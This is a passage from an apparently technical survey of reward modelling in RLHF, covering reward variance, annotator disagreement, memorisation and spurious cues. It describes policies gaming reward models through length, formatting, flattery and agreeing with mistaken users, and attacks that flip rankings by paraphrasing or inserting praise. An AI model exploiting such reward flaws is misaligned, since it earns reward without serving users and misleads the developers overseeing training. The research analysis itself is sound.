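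In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the push on each response equals its probability times how far its score is above the average. Under the accurate scorer, b scores 0.005 above the average, so its push is about 0.0025. The push on d is equally small because the policy hardly ever writes it. Under the rough scorer, b scores 0.5 above the average, so its push is about 0.25. The true reward therefore rises nearly 100 times as fast under the rough scorer at the start of training.

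If training ran long enough without a KL penalty, the order would reverse. The accurate scorer would eventually lead the policy to d, which is worth 1, and the rough scorer would lead it to b, which is worth 0.8. In this example, accuracy determines where the policy ends up, but how fast it gets there depends on variance. A developer with a fixed training budget may stop long before the accurate scorer's advantage appears.

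Razin and colleagues proved a general version of the slowdown. The time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy reward.

They then proved that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can make progress arbitrarily slow, and that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make progress fast by scoring one good response far above all the others. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy, since responses that are common under one policy may be rare under another. The proofs of the last two results assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, which no real language model has.

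None of this makes accuracy harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. With the accurate scorer above, best-of-n would choose d whenever d was among the samples, but with the rough scorer it would choose b over d.

### Reward variance in a real training run

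To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the gold model and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several proxy reward models. The proxies all started from the same network but differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. An additional, artificial reward model kept the gold model's ranking but made the scores closer together.

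| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold ranking with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a proxy beat training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

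After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the artificial one, which was built to be accurate but to train policies slowly. The bottom two rows of the table show the effect of reward variance more directly, because they differ only in the spacing of the scores.

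The table also shows why benchmark accuracy can mislead. The proxy trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest benchmark accuracy of the three but was the worst at ranking the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

High reward variance does not guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match.

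### What normalisation changes

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten makes their variance 100 times larger without changing what the model has learned, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing variances. Changing the scale of all the scores may not affect training much. Gao and colleagues point out that Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, largely cancels the change.

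However, rescaling scores doesn't fix poor spacing between them. If the accurate scorer in the four-response example used scores ten times as large, its variance would match the rough scorer's, but nearly all of that variance would come from c and d, which the policy hardly ever writes. Even then, the gap between a and b would be only 0.1, and the true reward would at first rise a tenth as fast as under the rough scorer.

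Normalising scores separately for each prompt helps more. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that the WorldPM team used, takes a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. In the example, 92% of groups of eight would contain only a and b. Within such a group, normalisation turns scores of 0.50 and 0.51 into exactly the same numbers as scores of 0 and 1, so the accurate scorer is no longer at a disadvantage.

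Dividing by the spread enlarges meaningless differences along with meaningful ones. If two answers are equally good and the proxy happens to rate them 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO produces a training signal as large as it would for a real difference in quality. Low variance then no longer means slow training, but the policy may learn more from the proxy's errors. Razin and colleagues used RLOO for their main runs, and RLOO doesn't divide by the spread, so the size of the effect they measured may not carry over to GRPO.

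### The accuracy paradox and the opposite result

Two studies from 2024 directly tested whether more accurate reward models train better policies and reached opposite conclusions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small language models to give long answers to factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied the accuracy of each by saving it at different points in training. The relevance model's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%. In all three tasks, reward models of moderate accuracy trained the best policies.

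The study's design makes this result hard to interpret. Three more reward models, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, scored the finished policies. The most accurate reward models used for training had reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the scoring models were hardly better than the models whose effects they were meant to compare. Chen and colleagues also searched for the best policy across many reward-model checkpoints and training lengths. Because many of those checkpoints were moderately accurate and only one was the most accurate, the best policy would usually come from a moderately accurate one by chance alone.

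Reward variance might explain part of the result. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate reward model. For factuality, it gave less varied scores, so variance can explain the results on at most two of the three tasks.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) compared four public reward models of about 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to clean a well-known preference dataset and measured each reward model's accuracy on it. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each reward model and asked three annotators to compare the trained policies' answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

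| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy's answer won | Policy's answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models generally trained better policies, and this finding has stronger evidence than the paradox because it rests on human judgments. But the comparison covers only four reward models, which came from different developers and differed in training data as well as accuracy. The two best tied on wins. One of the four was less accurate than chance, which can easily make accuracy look decisive. Liu and colleagues also scored the policies with Starling-34B, a larger relative of one of the four, and even it scored the policy trained with Pythia highest on the helpfulness prompts.

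The two results can be reconciled, because Liu and colleagues compared bad reward models with good ones, while Chen and colleagues compared a partly trained reward model with later versions of itself. A large difference in accuracy may well matter even if a gain of a few points in an already accurate model does not, especially if the spacing of the scores also changes.

Neither study tested expressiveness. Chen and colleagues used one network throughout and state that they did not vary its size or architecture. Extra training steps change only the network's capacity. Liu and colleagues chose reward models of equal size so that differences in size would not affect the comparison. The proxies in the reward-variance experiment also started from one network and differed in their training pairs. In all three cases, the researchers varied what a reward model had learned but kept the range of functions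 it could represent much the same.

The size sweeps varied that range, but they also changed the pretrained network. An experiment that separates the two would start from one pretrained network, train it on one set of human labels, and vary only how much of the network training can change. The labels would have to include people's mistakes, because otherwise the experiment couldn't show whether a more flexible reward model fits them.

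## Fitting the annotators instead of the target

A preference label records one person's choice on one occasion. A reward model flexible enough to fit every label will also fit whatever else influenced those choices, from a lapse of attention to the way a company hired its annotators. Some of these influences are error and some carry real information about what people want, so the amount of harm depends on which ones the model has fitted.

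### Four things mixed into the labels

Some labels are random errors, which the same person might not repeat. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where they had first called one response slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

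Other differences are stable personal tastes, such as always preferring short answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both annotators would pass a repeat test, because each applies their own reading consistently.

Whole groups also disagree. In the public dataset MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups still picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha treats this as a minimum, because pairs that each group agrees on internally tend to be easy. Across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different labels half the time.

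Finally, labels depend on how developers recruit annotators. If a developer hires more crowdworkers and fewer experts, the labels change even if no annotator's opinion does. Jha found that switching between the two groups did not change a ranking of six models, because most of the differences cancelled out in the averages. A reward model learns from individual labels, so Jha suspects that averaging does not protect it in the same way.

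Of the reasons annotators' labels differ, only random error is a mistake. Personal taste and group disagreement are information, but a single score per response can't represent them, because the same two scores can't rank response A above B for one reader and below B for another. Patterns caused by recruitment are artifacts of the dataset. Each label may be sincere, but the mix of labels reflects hiring decisions rather than the people who will use the policy.

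Which of these produced a label can't be identified from that label alone, and pairs usually get only one. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps only one of MultiPref's four labels per pair to imitate typical data collection. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that logically contradict each other and treats the remaining differences as genuine disagreement, but a careless choice that contradicts nothing would pass this filter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that even trained annotators with a written protocol kept meeting pairs they could not confidently judge.

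### What one score does with a divided vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students who rate its answers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which seriously harms the students who need it.

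Suppose that a mention is worth −1 point to 80% of students and 20 points to the other 20%, who are low-income. Its average value is 3.2 points. But 80% of the labels go against it, so the reward model scores an answer with the mention log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, below one without it. If the mention were worth 2,000 points to the low-income students, the labels and the score would be the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Their proof allows the reward model to be any function of the response, so more expressiveness of this kind would not change the ranking. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. Random error is much less of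 a problem, since the ranking by average value usually survives if the error affects all responses in the same way.

Developers can also make a reward model more expressive by having it output more than one number. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement among annotators can only shrink the gap between two answers' scores. The gap is zero both for two nearly identical answers and for two answers that split annotators into opposing camps. A reward model that predicts an average score and a spread for each response could in principle distinguish these cases.

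With this freedom, the predictions depend on the difference between two averages divided by their combined spread, so doubling every average and every spread changes no prediction. Preference labels therefore can't determine the scale of either, however many are collected. The more expressive model needs a different kind of data, so Fang and colleagues add two labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one.

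Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models with richer outputs on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's input does not include which instruction the annotator had. They used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

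| Output and training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both kinds | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, both kinds | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Bottom 1% of that distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The richer output alone made the problem worse. It helped only when the researchers judged each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, a cautious rule that penalizes answers on which the two kinds of label conflict. The experiment did not include training a policy.

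### Why one label can produce an enormous gap

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. The correct score gap is the log-odds, log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. But the dataset contains only one label for this pair, and it favours A. The loss on that label is 0.51 at a gap of 0.405, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the gap.

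The policy then magnifies the gap. If A and B start out equally likely, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β writes A e^(gap/β) times as often as B. With β = 0.1, the correct gap of 0.405 makes A about 58 times as likely (1.5^10), even though 40% of people prefer B. A gap of 5 makes A about 5 × 10^21 times as likely (e^50), so in practice the policy never writes B. There was also a 40% chance that the single label would favour B, in which case the policy would almost never write the response that most people prefer.

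This error shows up in the loss on fresh labels but not in accuracy, because the model still ranks the responses correctly. The loss averages 0.67 at the correct gap, 0.69 at a gap of 0 (guessing), and 2.0 at a gap of 5.

Expressiveness matters because the gap between a pair's scores can grow only if the reward model can change those scores without worsening its predictions for other pairs. Suppose 100 pairs differ by the same amount in one named feature, and the response with more of it won 60 times. A weighted sum of features has to give all 100 pairs the same gap, and the gap with the lowest loss is 0.405. A network that can tell the pairs apart by their wording can score each winner 5 points above the loser, including the 40 winners that had less of the feature.

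### How underfitting protects the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as the score of a response and minimises the usual loss on score gaps.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that skipping the reward model removes a useful safeguard. If every label for a pair favours A, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is infinite, and the optimal policy never writes B, however strong the KL penalty is. Labels can easily be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A 51% of the time.

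They observe that the reward model in RLHF usually ends up underfitted. Regularisation keeps the differences between its rewards well short of infinity, so the KL penalty still restrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it fits the labels by updating the policy directly, although developers can still stop training early.

Their own method, IPO, replaces the log-odds in the objective with the preference probability, which can't exceed 1. If two responses are equally likely before training and the penalty weight is 0.1, a unanimous vote makes the preferred response 148 (e^5) times as likely as the other, instead of infinitely more likely. A 60% vote makes it 2.7 times as likely, instead of 58 times.

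The argument supports limiting a reward model's capacity. It gives less reason to limit expressiveness, since the underfitted network could have represented the huge gap but training never produced it. A separate reward model doesn't guarantee protection either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case where a more expressive class of reward models leads RLHF to overfit and produce a worse policy than DPO, because the policy has limited freedom. In another of its cases, RLHF produces the better policy.

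Zhu and colleagues, who gave the three-option example, also propose a way to keep training without inflating the gaps. After each pass over the data, their method, *iterative data smoothing*, replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. Suppose A won a comparison, so the label is 1, and after one pass the model gives A a 55% chance of winning. With a weight of 0.7 on the prediction, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685. The gap that fits this label best is 0.78, so widening the gap without limit no longer improves the fit.

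The method relies on how quickly the scores change relative to the labels. If the data contain many comparisons of the same two responses, their scores reach the right gap before the labels have moved much. If the data contain only one comparison, the label moves towards even odds before the scores have changed much, so the gap stays small.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with a 6-billion-parameter gold model and sampled noisy labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. They trained proxies of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the proxies began to overfit after one or two passes, and policies trained against them overoptimised within a few thousand steps. With smoothing, the loss on fresh comparisons kept falling and the gold reward kept rising. The larger proxies improved more after the first pass, perhaps because they estimated the new labels more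 accurately.

Smoothing still depends on stopping training in time. According to Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the process stops changing only when every gap is zero and every label is at even odds, so training for long enough would erase what the model had learned. Smoothing also addresses only the variance in people's choices, and Zhu and colleagues accept that bias may contribute to overoptimisation too.

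### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured what reward models do with stray labels in real data in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They used two datasets in which people talked to chatbots and judged the replies. In PRISM, about 1,400 users from 38 countries scored responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. From COMMUNITY, they took about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses written by the same model. PRISM provided 57,900 preference pairs and COMMUNITY provided 137,000.

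For each dataset they trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets. Every user's pairs appeared in 20 of the subsets and were missing from the other five. For each pair they could then calculate its *counterfactual memorisation*:

average P(human choice wins) when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

If the reward models give the human's choice a 95% chance after training on the pair but only 40% without it, memorisation is 0.55. If they give it 95% either way, memorisation is zero, because the models could predict the choice from other people's labels. Most pairs were of this second kind.

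To find out which pairs the models had memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, such as length and politeness, and added the datasets' own information about users and models. They then used a small network to predict each pair's memorisation from this information, which explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY.

Much of the memorisation was of easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one response. The stronger the preference, the more confident the reward models were after training on the pair, but their confidence on unseen pairs barely changed. Verhoeven and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. Widening the gap between the two rewards in a pair that the model already ranks correctly reliably lowers the loss, even if it teaches the model nothing about other pairs.

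In PRISM, however, the training loss included scores for the strength of each user's preference, so the method may have produced some of this pattern. COMMUNITY has no such scores, which makes its similar result more convincing, but the researchers had to estimate preference strength from the small share of its prompts that several users had seen.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think an ideal reward model would memorise difficult and controversial pairs and work out the obvious ones from general rules. That is right for difficult pairs with a correct answer, but if a pair is controversial because people's tastes differ, memorising it means storing one person's preference as though it were everyone's. When they grouped pairs by how the reward models handled them, political topics on which users might disagree were typical of the group with only middling confidence,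 both in training and on unseen pairs, so the models had apparently not memorised these preferences completely.

The strongest predictor of memorisation in PRISM was which model had written each response. The reward models were not given the names of these models, but they learned to recognise the style of the ones users liked. They did badly on unseen pairs in which users had rejected a popular model's response, and they had to memorise such exceptions to fit them. Favouring a popular model's style is partly justified, since better models tend to write better answers. It becomes a problem if a policy can earn reward by copying that style without matching the model's quality.

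In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or choice of topics. But unlike the rest, nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised patterns left by how users were recruited. However, the wave and the level of education overlap too closely for the data to separate them. These users may instead have had different preferences, in which case the models had learned about a real disagreement between groups.

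### How much the memorisation matters

Memorising can help a reward model. If only a few people in the data ask for one-word answers, a model may have to memorise their choices to serve others like them. Verhoeven and colleagues accept this in general but argue that their reward models memorised the wrong things. They deliberately trained for three passes, although the models did best on validation data after one. The extra passes lowered accuracy only slightly, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. Developers who stop after one pass should see less memorisation. Accuracy may understate the damage, though, and they did not train policies to test the effect of any inflated gaps.

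Collecting more labels per pair reduces random error. With five labels on the 60% pair, the vote is unanimous only 9% of the time, so the best-fitting reward gap is usually finite. But five is still a small sample. The majority favours the less popular response 32% of the time, and a 4-to-1 vote implies a gap of 1.39, which becomes odds of about a million to one at a KL weight of 0.1.

Random errors also average out across pairs if the reward model has to apply the same rule to many of them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored 0.843 on the RewardBench test when trained on clean labels and 0.757 when half of the labels were random. Aouad and colleagues flipped a third of the labels and still got useful reward models. So flexible networks can still learn from noisy labels, although a benchmark score doesn't measure how well they would perform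 under heavy optimisation.

Averaging does not remove errors that lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful prompts were, and found that the less consistent annotators gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Part of this gap may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict reversed on 18.6% of prompts, but they did not test whether this produces a better reward model. Averaging also can't settle a disagreement between groups. More labels would only make the reward model in the Pell Grant example predict the majority's view with more confidence.

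The memorisation experiments provide little evidence about expressiveness itself. Verhoeven and colleagues adjusted only 2% of each network's weights, which probably reduced memorisation, and compared two sizes. When they repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter network, using ten training runs instead of 25, it memorised slightly more than the smaller one and did little better on unseen pairs. The same kinds of features predicted which pairs each network memorised. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. In the WorldPM experiments, which included models above that size, reliance on length fell as the reward models grew.

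## Learning features that only accompany good answers

A reward model that memorises stray labels makes mistakes about particular pairs. Spurious features such as length cause a wider problem, because they accompany preferred responses across thousands of pairs. A reward model that relies on such a feature does fairly well on unseen pairs from the same dataset, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the reliance.

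### Why the labels leave the reward undecided

Suppose the better answer in every pair of a dataset is also longer, by two units of length for each extra point of quality. One scorer uses quality alone, q. A second uses length alone, 0.5l. A third, 3q − l, rewards quality and penalises length. When two answers differ by one point of quality, and so by two units of length, all three scorers give a gap of 1. They make the same predictions on every pair, so no number of labels from this dataset can separate them. But the second scorer would give a long, poor answer a high score, while the other two would give it a low one.

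A reward model can learn to favour length even when labellers are unbiased. That makes the problem easier to solve than the one Armstrong and Mindermann described, because pairs in which the better answer isn't the longer one would correct it.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use a case like this in *RRM* to prove that ordinary reward-model training can't always determine whether an irrelevant cue influenced people's choices. Real datasets are less extreme, but if the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can still reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens.

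If a scorer is a weighted sum with k weights, and the differences between paired responses vary in only m independent directions, the weights can change in k − m independent directions without changing any prediction. In the example, k is 2 and m is 1, so the equally good scorers lie along a line. Adding a third feature that always rises in step with quality, such as the number of headings, raises k to 3 and leaves m at 1, so the equally good scorers fill a plane.

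A network can compute for itself a huge number of features that merely accompany good answers. A larger class of reward models therefore usually contains many more scorers that fit the data well, in addition to all those in the smaller class. But training may heavily favour some of these scorers over others, so their number alone doesn't show which one it will produce.

### High test accuracy and failed policies

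In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call a reward misidentified if it has a low error on test comparisons but produces a policy that does badly under the true reward. They used simulated robots, whose true reward is a known formula, so they could label comparisons without mistakes. For each task they recorded a trained expert that acted at random some of the time. They compared each of 324 recordings with every other, which gave 52,326 labelled pairs.

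| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success when trained on it | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failing policies above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards and not in the reinforcement learning.

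In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that a smaller signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions was better, when it should have learned that a smaller distance was better. Both decrease until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps decreasing as the spoon moves past it, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, faster joint rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the robot learned to spin.

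Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles. Performance improved dramatically on the reaching task but not on feeding, because the main error in feeding involved the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward. Removing inputs can also do great harm. When the reward model could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

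Tien and colleagues sampled noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and fewer than 3% of them were wrong. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse.

They also varied the capacity of the reward model, which makes this one of the few direct tests of the argument against expressive reward models. They compared a small network with one that had more than ten times as many weights, measuring each one's distance from the true reward in a way that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. The results matched the argument's prediction. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the policy reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

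The results for the policies are more mixed. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks produced worse policies, but they were also less accurate on held-out data, so this was ordinary overfitting that a developer would notice. With 52,326 comparisons, performance on the feeding task improved steadily as the network grew. Performance on the reaching task improved at first, then fell below that of the smallest network. These networks learned from scratch, which makes the comparison cleaner than in language models, where larger models also have better pretraining. However, the networks are tiny, and the distances come from a single pair of them.

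### Length, hedging and agreement

Current language reward models still rely on surface cues such as length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (roughly 180 and 170 words), and then with a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). Padding should make no difference. The oldest model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but often picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored the short wrong answer above the long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

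Confidence was another cue. When Fein and colleagues put an expression of doubt before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred wrong answers without the doubt to the same answers with it. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise get right, they preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

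*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts that contain a user's misconception. Public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. For a substantial share of prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested the cause by adding a flattering phrase to part of a training dataset. On natural examples, a standard Bradley–Terry model trained on this data was generally the least accurate of the models tested, especially when the phrase was common.

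Policies learn to use such cues during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* lists length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain short phrases among the patterns that policies often exploit to earn more reward without serving people better.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for these cues inside the network. Its experiments tried to reverse the ranking of response pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly. One method used the reward model's gradients to find the most influential words and had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms. Another added a sentence to the worse response calling it helpful and safe, and added a warning to the better one.

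The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model, a classifier using the raw activity distinguished paraphrased pairs from the originals with only 51% accuracy. Using the autoencoder's features, it reached 95%, which suggests the reversals depend on a fairly small set of features. A correction trained on these features restored the right ranking for 81% of the pairs with added sentences, but for only 21% of the paraphrased ones.

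These figures cover only pairs on which the attack succeeded, so they don't measure how often ordinary rewording changes a ranking. The added sentences are also a questionable test, because a reader might reasonably take into account a warning that a response is misleading.

### Cues that carry real information

Removing all effect of length from a reward model would be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that scores rise with length when the extra words are informative, and that the relationship flattens beyond about 100 tokens, as we would expect if each further word adds less. Length also overlaps with other cues, such as flattery. The same paper cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that a policy trained to exploit only one of these two cues gave answers that were both longer and more flattering.

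Fein and colleagues encountered this overlap when they tried to remove biases from a reward model. They averaged the model's internal activity over padded answers and subtracted the average over concise ones, then removed the resulting direction from the activity before computing the score. This reduced the length bias with little loss of accuracy. The same method failed for the bias toward agreeing with users, because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or doing other damage.

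Training on preferences can also weaken a stylistic cue. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had a language model tag 19 features in a public preference dataset and estimated how much each one added to a reward model's score. Before the reward model was trained on that dataset, eloquence added 1.40 points and harmlessness subtracted 0.85. Afterwards, eloquence added 0.81 and harmlessness added 2.09. Training made this fairly small model's scores depend less on style and more on the intended target. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone still made the model more likely to rank a pair wrongly.

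### Breaking the link between cue and label

One remedy is to give less weight in training to pairs that the reward model seems to rank by surface cues. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) make edited copies of each preferred response, with plainer formatting or less padding but the same content. During training, they measure how much the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses changes when an edited copy replaces the original, and add a penalty if the ranking flips. The total is the pair's sensitivity, and the pair's weight is 1 minus the sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1. If the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the weight is 0.7. If it drops from 0.8 to −0.1, the change is 0.9 even before the penalty, so the weight is 0.1.

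On the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3% to 50.0%, while accuracy on the easy part barely changed. When the researchers computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, because the reward model had not yet learned the shortcuts the weights were meant to counter. The method depends on the edits being harmless, and the researchers concede that some may remove useful information.

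Liu, Xiong and colleagues' method needs no edits and no list of suspected cues. It uses responses to other prompts, in four steps.

1. Take a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses.
2. Shuffle the dataset twice to draw two other examples, which supply four responses to different prompts. The original prompt now has six candidate responses, which form 15 pairs.
3. Label the pairs. The original pair keeps its human label. In the eight pairs with one response to the prompt and one to another prompt, the relevant response wins. The six pairs with no relevant response are ties.
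4. Train the reward model on the original pairs together with the new ones.

Suppose that 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones use bold type. In the original pairs, bold type strongly predicts the winner. In the eight mixed pairs, it doesn't help predict the winner, because the relevant response may be either the preferred or the rejected one and so uses bold type as often as the irrelevant responses do. In the six tied pairs, any score for bold type increases the loss. A reward model that adds points for bold type therefore has a higher loss on most of its training data.

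With a 9-billion-parameter language model, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu, Xiong and colleagues also trained policies by DPO on preferences from the two reward models, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. A gain that large is hard to attribute to noise, although a language model judged the responses.

The augmentation comes with a proof that the extra pairs remove the influence of cues that don't depend on the prompt. But a flexible reward model could still learn to add points for bold type only when the response is relevant, a rule that fits the original pairs, the mixed pairs and the ties equally well. The augmentation therefore works partly because this conditional rule is harder to learn than one that ignores bold type. It also can't be expected to remove a preference for agreement, because whether a response agrees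 with the user depends on what the user wrote.

### Smaller models rely more on length

In language models, the evidence mostly suggests that larger reward models rely less on spurious features, so expressiveness is probably not the main cause of that reliance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and similar methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Length alone explained much more of the variation in DPO scores for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two.

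Length also explained more when a strong penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one that is tightly constrained, relies on simpler features. When they penalised length in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, overoptimisation remained and may have become worse, so length was not the only problem.

Other comparisons also favor larger reward models. Larger WorldPM reward models relied less on length. In Fein and colleagues' tests, two reward models from the same training pipeline sided with a mistaken user in 43% of cases at 0.6 billion parameters and 24% at 8 billion. Under standard training, Liu, Miao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter reward model scored 41.3% on the hard part of RM-Bench, worse than guessing, while their 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.8%. The length limit on training texts was also twice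 as high for the larger model, so size may not explain the whole difference, and Liu, Miao and colleagues say they have not fully explored the role of capacity.

All these comparisons change pretraining along with size. A larger language model is better at recognising a correct or relevant answer before it sees any preference labels. It may rely less on length because it can already judge correctness and relevance.

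### Two rewards from one language model

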